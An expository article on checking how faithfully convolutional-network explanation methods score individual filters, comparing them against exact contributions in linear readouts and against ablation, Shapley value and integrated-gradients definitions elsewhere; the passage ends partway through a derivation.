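# Testing explanations of convolutional networks against the true contributions of their filters

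## What does it mean for a filter to contribute to a prediction?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that detects patterns in an image with small grids of learned weights, called filters, and combines the detections into a prediction, such as the class "wolf". A single layer can hold thousands of filters. Several explanation methods give each filter in a layer a score for its part in one prediction. Checking such a score requires knowing the filter's actual contribution, which is the amount, positive or negative, that the filter adds to the output for that image. In one common kind of network, this amount is the product of two numbers that anyone with access to the network can look up.

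### From pixels to a class score

In convolution, a filter (or kernel) slides across the input, and at each position the network multiplies each of the filter's weights by the input value beneath it and adds up the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Take a 3×3 filter whose rows each read −1, 0, 1. Over a patch whose rows each read 0, 0, 1, dark on the left and bright on the right, the sum is 3. Over a uniformly bright patch it is 0, and over the mirror image of the first patch it is −3. This filter detects one kind of vertical edge. It fits into a 4×4 input at four positions, so its output is a 2×2 grid, called the filter's feature map or channel. Every filter in the layer produces its own map, and the next layer takes all the maps as input, which lets later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns than edges.

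Between convolutions, the network usually applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The −3 for the mirrored edge above becomes 0. The resulting numbers in the map are the filter's activations. Pooling then shrinks a map by replacing each small region with its average or maximum.

The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a survey, defines logits as the output of the last linear layer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

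### The linear readout

Networks differ in how they get from the last feature maps to the logits. Older designs passed the maps through several fully connected layers, in which every number feeds into every unit of the next layer. *Network In Network* (2013) replaced these layers, which overfit easily, with global average pooling, which averages each final map to one number. Its design had one map per class and sent the averages straight to softmax. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) worked with the linear readout, a more flexible arrangement in which a single layer of weights stands between the averages and softmax.

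Write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation of filter k at row i and column j, and N for the number of positions in the map. The averaged activation is

aₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The class in question has one weight wₖ for each filter and one constant b, the bias. Its logit is

logit = b + Σₖ wₖaₖ

Each filter has its own term in this sum, so doubling one filter's activation doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged. The contribution of filter k is its term, cₖ = wₖaₖ, and the contributions add up to the logit minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. They also sum the activations over positions instead of averaging them as above, which gives the same logit if the weights are N times smaller.

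*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, which are still standard in image work and end in exactly this way. The 50-layer version has 2,048 final maps of 7×7 positions each. A final map is not the output of a single filter, because a residual network adds the output of a block's last convolution, channel by channel, to a copy of the block's input and then applies ReLU. The map therefore also carries material from earlier layers. The arithmetic of the readout still holds, but the contribution strictly belongs to the channel, and "filter" is shorthand for it.

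Other networks must be modified first. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of three well-known classifiers with a linear readout. VGGnet's error rate, counting a prediction as wrong when the true class was not among the top five, rose from 11.4 to 12.2 percent. AlexNet's rose more, from 19.5 to 26.3 percent, and recovered only when they added two convolutional layers.

Some current networks use averaging without the linear readout. The classifier in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), which sorts retinal scans into four categories, averages 256 maps, but then passes the averages through 256 further units with ReLU before the output layer. If one of those units receives −4 from one filter and 3 from another, its total is −1 and its output is 0. Removing the −4 raises the output to 3, while removing the 3 leaves it at 0. Each filter's contribution therefore depends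 on the other filter, and multiplying a weight by an activation is no longer enough to determine it. There are several competing definitions of contribution for such cases.

### Activation, weight and contribution

A layer with four filters is enough to show how easily one can mistake something else for a contribution. The bias is 0.

| Filter | Averaged activation (a) | Class weight (w) | Contribution (c = w × a) |
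|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The logit is 3 + 1 − 4 + 2 = 2.

Activation measures how strongly a filter's pattern is present in the image. Filters 3 and 4 both have an activation of 4, but filter 4 raises the logit by 2 and filter 3 lowers it by 4. Filter 3's contribution is the largest of the four in magnitude. If the class is "wolf" and filter 3 responds to dog collars, a collar in the image lowers the wolf score. After ReLU, an averaged activation is never negative, so in this kind of network a negative contribution always comes from a negative weight.

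The weight is the same for every image. It is the contribution of one unit of activation, so a filter's total contribution also depends on how strongly the filter activates. Filter 2 has by far the largest weight but the smallest contribution in absolute value, because its pattern is barely present in this image. In another image, with an activation of 5, the same filter would contribute 10. Zhou and colleagues write that the weight indicates the "importance" of a filter for a class, which is reasonable for the class in general but misleading when applied to a single image.

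The distinction matters because many explanation methods start from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one quantity rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight, and the gradient times the input gives parts that add up to the class score (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*). In the toy example, raising filter 2's activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, while the same increase in filter 1 raises it by 0.03. Yet filter 1 supplies three times as much of the logit as filter 2 does. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity measures what would make the picture more or less of a car, which is different from what makes it a car. For a feature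 to help make it a car, on their account, the feature has to be present and the model has to react to it.

The contributions so far are to the logit of one class, but a prediction is a choice among classes. If the toy class has a single rival with a logit of 0, softmax gives it a probability of about 0.88. Adding 5 to both logits does not change that probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If filter 1 also has a weight of 0.3 for the rival class, it adds 3 to both logits and does not affect the choice between them. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, consider this a basic weakness of explanations built on logits, because two networks with identical predictions can produce different explanation maps.

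Probabilities, however, change little with the logits when the network is confident. With one rival class at a logit of 0, raising the logit from 2 to 3 adds about 0.07 to the probability, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 0.00003. Gradients of the probability therefore nearly vanish for the most confident predictions. Grabska-Barwińska works with logits for this reason. Logits are also the only outputs to which filter contributions add up exactly. But the resulting claim is narrower, because it covers support for one class and not the choice of that class over another.

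### Why score filters when people look at pixels?

Most people meet these explanations as heatmaps, pictures in which bright colours mark the regions that supposedly mattered. Many heatmaps are built out of filter scores. The averaging step and the weighting step of the linear readout can trade places, which turns the formula for the logit into

logit = b + (1/N) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j) ]

The bracket holds one number for each position. Zhou and colleagues enlarge these numbers to the size of the image, colour them in, and call the result a class activation map. This heatmap sums the same terms as a list of filter contributions, but over filters for each position rather than over positions for each filter. Later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps but replace wₖ with scores computed in other ways. The feature maps are fixed for a given image and network, so the scores alone determine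 how good the heatmap is, as Jung and Oh (2021) observe in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, but a heatmap can look fine even when its filter scores are bad.

The contributions of filters are also much easier to check than those of pixels. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, and dozens of nonlinear layers separate them from the logit, whereas often only one multiplication separates the final maps from it. Jung and Oh describe the part of the network after the last convolution as fully linear in residual networks and nearly linear in VGG networks.

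Scoring filters also shows what counted toward a prediction as well as where, if each filter detects one meaningful pattern, but this assumption is less well supported. Jung and Oh expect each map to carry a distinct high-level meaning, and Zhou and colleagues expect something similar based on earlier work, but neither derivation depends on this being true. A filter that responds to a mixture of textures still has an exact contribution, even if nobody can describe in words what the filter detected.

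### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose that filter 1 of the toy layer responds to snow and filter 2 to pointed ears. In this image, filter 1 contributed 3 to the prediction of "wolf" and filter 2 contributed 1. An explanation that ranks ears first is therefore wrong about the network, even though most viewers will find it sensible because it fits what they know about wolves.

In their opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They write about language processing, but their argument applies equally well here. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. They argue that people cannot detect this fault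 by judging the explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

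*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness more modestly, as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. In its examples, an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, lead a developer to repair the wrong fault, or misinform a refused loan applicant in the United States, whom the lender must by law tell the principal reasons for the refusal.

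*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two heatmap methods on 200 test images, and the one with the sharper maps was less faithful. When the network received only the region that this method had marked, its confidence in the predicted class fell by 97.4 percent on average. I would treat that number with caution.

A mostly masked picture is unlike the photographs the network learned from, and Grabska-Barwińska warns that altered images can confuse a network in ways that have little to do with the quality of the explanation.

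### Comparing scores with contributions

Tests of faithfulness often lack a ground truth to compare explanations against. Kim and colleagues say this makes explanation methods difficult to evaluate, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The methods also disagree with each other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split a prediction into contributions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider the question of which of two methods is correct usually ill-posed, because each method rests on its own assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. The linear readout leaves much less room for such disagreement. If zero activation is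 taken to mean that a filter is absent, filter 3 of the toy layer contributes −4, so a high positive score for it is wrong.

For each of many images, the test measures how well the vector of scores that an explanation method gives the filters agrees with the vector of their true contributions. For the toy layer, the true vector is (3, 1, −4, 2). A method that returned the bare weights, (0.3, 2, −1, 0.5), would get every sign right but rank filter 2 highest instead of filter 1. One that returned the activations, (10, 0.5, 4, 4), would correctly rank filter 1 highest but miss that filter 3 counts against the class. A method that returned (30, 10, −40, 20) would get every sign, rank and proportion right, but every magnitude would be ten times too large. Whether that result is perfect or poor depends on the measure of agreement.

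## What can serve as the true contribution?

A filter's true contribution is unambiguously the product wₖaₖ only in a linear readout. Testing explanation scores in other kinds of network first requires a definition of the true contribution. Three common definitions are single ablation, the Shapley value and integrated gradients, which give the same value in a linear readout but can differ greatly elsewhere.

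### Three definitions

Let F be the logit of one class, as a function of the n feature maps of the layer under study. Each definition compares the actual maps with a baseline, a value that represents a filter's absence. The baseline is zero for now.

Ablation is the simplest of the three. One sets a single map to its baseline, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

ablationₖ = F(all maps) − F(all maps, with map k at its baseline)

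A positive number means the filter was raising the logit. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) applies the same formula to single input features and calls it Occlusion-1. Computing the contributions of all the filters takes one run of the later layers per filter, plus one with every filter in place. For the 2,048 final maps of a 50-layer residual network, that is 2,049 runs per image.

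The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with every map at its baseline and switch the maps to their actual values one at a time, in some order. When filter k's turn comes, the output changes by some amount. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

Shapleyₖ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with k) − F(S) ]

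Here S runs over every set of filters that leaves out k, |S| is the number of filters in S, and F(S) is the output when only the filters in S have their actual values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the filters in S come before k.

Jung and Oh apply this definition to whole feature maps. An exact calculation needs one run for each possible set of filters, which is 2⁵¹² runs for the 512 filters at the end of a VGG16 network. They therefore switch the filters on one at a time in random orders, up to 100 per image, and average over those orders. Using 100 orders still takes about 51,000 runs, because each order needs one run per filter.

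*Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimates Shapley values for all 17,216 filters before the logits of Inception-v3, an image classifier. These values measure a filter's contribution to the network's overall performance rather than to one prediction, but both kinds of value require a lot of computation. The paper's algorithm identifies only the 100 most important filters and stops sampling a filter once it is clearly in or out of that group. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples, while the new algorithm needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

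Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. This method raises all activations together, in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, and adds up the gradients on the way. For a filter with activation aₖ and baseline rₖ, the formula is

IGₖ = (aₖ − rₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aₖ dt, with the gradient taken at r + t(a − r)

The integral is the average gradient along the path as t goes from 0 to 1. For a full map, one applies the formula at each position and adds the results. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps between 20 and 300, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient for AlexNet. Each step yields the gradients of all filters at once, so a wide layer needs no more steps than a narrow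 one.

### Agreement in the linear readout

With a zero baseline, all three definitions give wₖaₖ in a linear readout. Zeroing map k removes only its term from the sum, so ablation gives wₖaₖ. Switching the filter on adds that same term whichever filters are already on, so the average over orders is also wₖaₖ. The gradient is wₖ at every point of the path, and multiplying it by the change in activation, aₖ − 0, gives wₖaₖ. For filter 3 of the toy layer, all three definitions give −4.

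This agreement depends on linearity. Ancona and colleagues study ablation, integrated gradients and three related methods. They prove that the scores of the features in a set add up to the effect of removing the whole set, for every set, only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. A single score per feature cannot represent an interaction between two features.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a more general reason to trust wₖaₖ. They consider methods with three properties: the scores add up to the output minus its value at the baseline (completeness), a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero, and when two models are added together, their scores add too. In a linear model with a zero baseline, a method with these properties must return the weight times the activation. In a smooth nonlinear model, its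 scores can differ from the gradient times the distance from the baseline, and the paper's bound on the difference grows with the curvature of the model.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau find these requirements too restrictive, and they write that researchers have no consensus on what a correct explanation is. Their framework keeps only the rule about sums of models. In one version, for two features that range from 0 to 1, the score of the first feature is the output averaged over all values of the second. For the model w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, that score is w₁a₁ + w₂/2, which includes half the weight of the second feature. It may be useful as a typical output for a given a₁, but it is hard to see as the first filter's contribution. So for the linear readout, wₖaₖ is about as secure as a ground truth can be.

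### Two filters and a nonlinear layer

The definitions can disagree even when there are only two filters. Suppose that each filter has an activation of 1 and that the later layers compute min(1, a₁ + a₂), so the output is 1. Removing either filter leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives each filter a contribution of 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the filters can be added. The first filter added raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives each filter 0.5. As both activations rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each filter is 1 until both reach 0.5, where their sum is 1, and 0 after that.

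If the later layers instead compute ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), one filter alone produces an output of 0, and both together again produce 1. Removing either filter lowers the output to 0, so ablation gives each filter 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, because the first filter added raises the output by 0 and the second raises it by 1. Integrated gradients also gives each 0.5, because the gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second.

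The Shapley value and integrated gradients agree here only because the two filters are interchangeable. They differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the output is min(a₁, a₂), with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. Integrated gradients follows a straight path along which a₂ is always three times a₁, so a₁ alone determines the minimum and receives the full credit of 1. The Shapley value gives each filter 0.5, since the output is zero if either activation is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

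| Output | Activations | Value | Ablation | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| min(a₁, a₂) | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The ceiling in the first row is a case of saturation, in which the output stops responding to changes in the inputs that produced it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to show that both ablation and plain gradients can miss inputs that matter. Saturation also happens in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled images up from black and measured the output of a trained Inception network. For most images, the output had flattened by a fifth of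 full intensity. The scores before softmax and the outputs of intermediate layers also flattened.

### The case for each definition

Ablation is the right measure for someone who wants to know what happens if one filter is removed and everything else stays in place. An engineer considering deleting filter 1 from the network with the ceiling should learn that the deletion would not change the output. The number is also easy to check, because it is the difference between two outputs that the network really produces, with no averaging over orders or paths.

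Ablation results are misleading when read as shares of the output. Both filters score zero, which suggests that neither mattered, yet deleting both takes the output from 1 to 0. Jung and Oh object that ablation scores do not add up to the change in output, and they treat ablation as a poor approximation of the Shapley value. That objection matters only if the aim was to divide up the output.

The Shapley value is designed to divide the output among the filters. It credits a filter for what it adds to every possible combination of the other filters, so a backup filter still receives some credit. Jung and Oh choose it because it is the only additive score with three properties: the scores add up to the output change, an absent feature scores zero, and a filter's score does not fall when the network changes so that the filter adds more. However, computing it takes many runs, and the result does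 not describe any single intervention; in the first example, removing filter 1 never lowers the output by 0.5.

Integrated gradients also divides up the whole output, with much less computation. It describes how the output grows as all the filters' activations rise together to their actual values. Economists call the same calculation Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, a way to split the cost of a project according to what each participant demands. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the one that follows a straight path always treats interchangeable features alike. This result does not apply to the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, each of which raises one activation at a time.

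The straight path can also pass through points where the gradient is undefined. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that path methods are well defined where the gradient exists and is continuous, which may not be the case in networks with ReLU or maximum functions. Usually this is harmless, because the path crosses a kink at a single point. But for min(a₁, a₂) with both activations at 1, the whole path runs along the kink, so the contribution assigned to each filter depends on the software's convention for the gradient there.

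Ancona and colleagues saw the practical difference when they removed pixels one at a time, highest scores first, from the input to a network that reads handwritten digits. At first the ablation ranking made the output fall faster, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients overtook it. White pixels in the background had little effect when removed alone but a good deal when many were removed together, which is probably why ablation missed them. In a wider set of tests, they removed random groups of features and compared the output change with the sum of the scores. In every experiment, the correlation for ablation fell steadily as the groups grew.

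The choice of ground truth can therefore determine in advance which explanation method does best in a test. In the network with the ceiling, a method that scores the filters 0.5 and 0.5 agrees perfectly with the Shapley value but is wrong when judged against ablation. A method that works by ablation will naturally match an ablation ground truth. Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many reported failures of explanation methods to the choice of output, baseline, path or type of disturbance.

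### The baseline

Nothing so far has questioned the zero baseline. In a linear readout with baseline activation rₖ, all three definitions give

wₖ(aₖ − rₖ)

so the baseline matters even where the definitions agree. Filter 3 of the toy layer has a weight of −1 and an activation of 4. Against zero, it contributes −4. Now suppose that its activation averages 6 over the dataset. Against that average it contributes −1 × (4 − 6) = +2.

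Both numbers are correct. If filter 3 is again the dog-collar filter, the collar pattern in this image lowers the wolf score by 4 compared with no such pattern. But the pattern is weaker here than in most images, and this weakness raises the wolf score by 2 compared with a typical image. Completeness does not rule out either number. If the other three filters keep their zero baselines, the contributions become 3, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. This is exactly the difference between the logit, which is 2, and its value at the new baseline, which is −6.

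*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, separates the two effects by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. For filter 3, the average contributes −6 and the deviation +2, so zero ablation gives their sum, −4. A filter that is equally active in every image may support the class or count against it, but it doesn't distinguish this image from the others. It can therefore have a large contribution under zero ablation and none under mean ablation.

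Evidence from language models suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters most where average activations are far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed small groups of units from seven models and compared the loss of grammatical accuracy under the two methods. The results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, whose average activations were close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT2, where averages often differed from zero. Feature maps after ReLU are more like GPT2 in this respect, because they contain no negative values and so any filter that is ever active has a positive average.

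Researchers give different reasons for their baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with what would happen without it, and they recommend a baseline where the prediction is neutral, such as a black image. Jung and Oh choose zero because a map of zeros adds nothing to the heatmap, but this reason has little bearing on the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), another study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value to the model. It lists alternatives including the mean, the activation from a different input, and a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance the least.

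Shrikumar and colleagues offer the most useful rule for choosing a baseline, which is to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use a blank background. For DNA, they use the usual frequencies of the four letters or average over shuffled copies of the sequence. The sign of a filter's contribution is meaningful only relative to a baseline, so a test has to use the same baseline for the explanation method and the ground truth.

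### States the network never met in training

Zeroing a map can also create a combination of activations that no image would produce. Suppose that filters 1 and 2 detect almost the same texture, so their activations are nearly equal in every training image, and that a later unit computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂). This unit stays close to 0 during training, so training hardly shapes how the rest of the network responds to large values of it. If both activations are 5, zeroing filter 2 raises the unit from 0 to 5, and the logit may rise or fall sharply. Ablation measures that change accurately, but the change reveals little about how the network handles photographs.

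Replacing the map with its average, called mean ablation, makes the jump smaller. If filter 2 averages 4, the unit rises only to 1. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes mean ablation as a partial remedy that reduces the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation. Some risk remains because the average of one map may still be unusual in combination with the actual values of the others.

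The Shapley value is more exposed to this problem because it averages over every mixture of present and absent filters. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures distort its results. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) observes that performance falls toward zero when only a few filters remain. Part of an exact Shapley value therefore comes from networks that no longer work. The paper's algorithm saves time by stopping the calculation at that point.

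Integrated gradients avoids those mixtures, but it also evaluates the network in unfamiliar states. Halfway along the path, for example, every map has half its normal strength. In the Inception network whose output flattened at a fifth of full intensity, nearly all of the credit for a prediction would come from images that are almost black.

None of this affects the linear readout. Raising filter k's activation by one unit changes the logit by wₖ, whatever the other filters' activations are, so an unfamiliar combination of activations is no harder to interpret than a familiar one.

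### Removing a filter and retraining without it

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, distinguishes two procedures that are both called ablation. One deletes a component from a trained network and reruns the network. The other builds the network without the component and trains it from scratch. Their results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Tian studied convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence. In the main task, the sequence is a simulated chromosome and the label is the population from which each stretch descends. The convolutions reach 9 positions with one block and 2,049 with the full network's nine blocks. When the eight blocks that extend this reach were deleted from the trained network, accuracy fell by 35.11 percentage points. A network trained from the start without them was only 4.23 points less accurate than the full network, so the loss from deletion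 was 8.3 times as large. On real human chromosome data, the losses were 29.19 and 1.81 points, a ratio of 16.1.

The normalization layers, which rescale activations by their mean and spread, were the cause. In these networks they calculated both over the whole sequence, so every position received a summary of all the others without going through the convolutions. Each block contained such layers, so deleting the blocks removed part of what supplied this summary. A network trained with a single block learned to get the summary from its remaining normalization layers.

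To check this, Tian changed only the normalization and kept the task, architecture and data fixed. When the layers computed statistics separately at each position, the performance loss was 0.4371 with deletion and 0.3741 with retraining, a ratio of 1.2. When they computed statistics over the sequence and across groups of channels, the losses were 0.4099 and 0.0452, a ratio of 9.1. This is convincing evidence that normalization causes the difference, even though each result rests on only three training runs.

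The two procedures also gave different estimates of the effect of task difficulty. In a milder version of the test, Tian measured how much of the network's accuracy above chance remained after it lost its longest-range blocks. With deletion, the remaining share fell from 0.79 on the easiest task to 0.28 on the hardest, which would suggest that hard tasks rely far more on distant context. With retraining, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

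The large ratios do not carry over directly to ordinary image classifiers. Residual networks for images normally use batch normalization, which relies on fixed statistics after training, and Tian found a ratio of 1.3 with that kind of layer. Tian also removed whole blocks, not single filters. More generally, deleting a component may delete something else too. Tian considers ablation the right procedure when it deletes only the component.

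Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, asked whether ablation predicts how well a network performs after retraining. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. Oracle pruning chooses the parts whose removal increases the training error least before any retraining, and many faster pruning criteria approximate it. Feng and colleagues trained about 37,000 models. In the main experiments on convolutional networks, they removed different sets of filters, usually half the filters of each pruned layer, and recorded the training error before retraining and the test accuracy afterwards.

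They compared error before retraining with accuracy after it using Kendall's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the two put pairs of pruned networks in the same order or in opposite orders. If ablation were a good guide, networks with low error before retraining would have high accuracy after it, and the correlation would be clearly negative. It was 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. For VGG19, 71.2 percent of the sampled networks ended up more accurate than the one ablation had picked as best. The figures for ResNet56 and ResNet18 were 25.3 and 36.88 percent, so for those two networks ablation still beat a random choice, though not by much.

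The result was different for a tiny digit classifier with ten filters per layer, where Feng and colleagues could try every possible combination. Ablation was informative there when it did limited damage. Removing two filters from one layer gave correlations between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. Removing eight gave −0.44 in one layer, −0.09 in another and +0.24 in the third.

Heavy damage may explain part of the failure in the larger networks as well. Feng and colleagues also pruned a vision transformer, an image classifier built on attention instead of convolution, in ten different ways. Before retraining, all ten versions had a training loss of about 7.0, no better than guessing evenly among the 1,000 classes, which would give about 6.9. None of the ten networks still worked, so the small differences between them could hardly predict how well each would recover. If halving the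 layers did similar harm to the convolutional networks, their near-zero correlations are weak evidence about the removal of a single filter.

The retrained network is the wrong reference for testing explanations. Suppose a wolf classifier relies on a snow filter, and a new version trained without this filter learns to detect snow with another one. The new version is just as accurate, so the retraining measure gives the filter a contribution of zero, even though the original network used it to classify an image as a wolf. Feng and colleagues accept that oracle pruning remains valid when no retraining follows, and explaining an existing network's prediction never involves retraining.

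## How do explanation methods score filters?

Researchers designed most filter scores to draw heatmaps. These heatmap methods descend from the class activation map (CAM), and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes them as the dominant family for showing which parts of an image mattered. Each method gives filter k a coefficient αₖ and sums the feature maps, weighted by these coefficients. The Taylor score and layer-wise relevance propagation have other origins but also give each filter a number. Some formulas measure the effect of one unit of a filter's activation, while others measure the effect of its whole activation.

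### Weights and gradients

CAM uses the class weight itself:

αₖ = wₖ

For the toy layer, this gives (0.3, 2, −1, 0.5) and requires no computation beyond the forward pass, the run from image to logit that produces the prediction. But such weights exist only in a network with a linear readout.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction. Their method takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every activation in a map and averages over the N positions:

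αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

A backward pass computes these gradients by working from the output towards the input. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, which stops at the chosen layer. It works for any differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply it to networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

In a linear readout, each activation enters the logit with weight wₖ/N, so the gradients in the map all equal wₖ/N, as does their average. With 7×7 maps, the toy layer's coefficients are about (0.006, 0.041, −0.020, 0.010). The main text of *Grad-CAM* gives the coefficient as exactly wₖ, but the derivation in its appendix holds only up to the factor 1/N. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) writes the method with a sum instead of an average, which gives wₖ. The factor is the same for every filter in the layer, so it does not affect a heatmap that software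 rescales, but it would affect a test that compares magnitudes.

When later layers are nonlinear, the gradient can vary between positions, and averaging discards this variation. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) shows that Grad-CAM can then violate the dummy axiom, the rule that a feature with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. For example, suppose a map has two positions with activations 0 and 6 and gradients 2 and 0, and the output does not depend on the second position. The average gradient is 1, so the heatmap value at the second position is 1 × 6 = 6 instead of 0.

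*Grad-CAM++* (2017) replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ ρₖ(i, j) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j))

ρₖ(i, j) = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃ Σ Aₖ)

Here Y is the class score, D₂ and D₃ are its second and third derivatives with respect to the activation at that position, and Σ Aₖ is the total activation of the map. The formula is meant to highlight all relevant regions equally, whereas Grad-CAM highlights some parts of an object only faintly.

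The formula breaks down if Y is the logit of a linear readout, because D₂ and D₃ are then both zero and ρ is zero divided by zero. It works if Y is e raised to the power of the logit. The derivatives are then powers of the first gradient times Y, so one backward pass is enough, and some algebra gives

αₖ = e^F × ReLU(wₖ) / (2 + cₖ)

Without the common factor e^F, the coefficients for the toy layer are 0.06, 0.67, 0 and 0.125. Filter 3 gets zero because its gradient is negative. For the other filters, a larger contribution increases the denominator, so if two filters have the same positive weight, the one that contributes more gets the lower coefficient. This is reasonable for a heatmap that should show small objects as clearly as large ones, but a measure of contribution should do the opposite.

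In a layer with hundreds of filters, most contributions are probably much smaller than 2. The denominator is then close to 2 for nearly every filter, so the method returns approximately the positive weights times a constant. This agrees with the conclusion of *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022). The paper also reports that some implementations called Grad-CAM use only the positive gradients, so anyone testing Grad-CAM should check which version the software computes.

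### From an effect per unit to a contribution

Explanation methods also differ in whether they measure a filter's weight or its contribution. Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attributions, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes, from global attributions, which describe the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline.

The coefficients of CAM and Grad-CAM are local, and multiplying them by the filter's activation turns them into contributions. In the linear readout, Grad-CAM's coefficient is wₖ/N and the map's total activation is Naₖ, so their product is wₖaₖ. For filter 1 of the toy layer with 7×7 maps, the product is (0.3/49) × 490 = 3.

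If the gradient varies over the map, the multiplication has to come before the sum:

Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This quantity is gradient times activation, summed over positions. In the map with two positions, it is 2 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0. Grad-CAM instead multiplies the average gradient by the total activation, which gives 1 × 6 = 6. The two results agree only if gradient and activation are uncorrelated across positions, as they are when the gradient is constant.

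XGrad-CAM avoids the problem by giving active positions more weight in the average. As *Cluster-CAM* states the formula, the coefficient is

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ [ Aₖ(i, j) / Σ Aₖ ] × ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The method's designers derived it from two axioms, sensitivity and conservation (also called completeness). Jung and Oh note that the coefficients satisfy these axioms only as far as possible and that the derivation covers only networks with ReLU.

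The denominator Σ Aₖ is the same at every position. Multiplying the coefficient by the map's total activation therefore cancels it:

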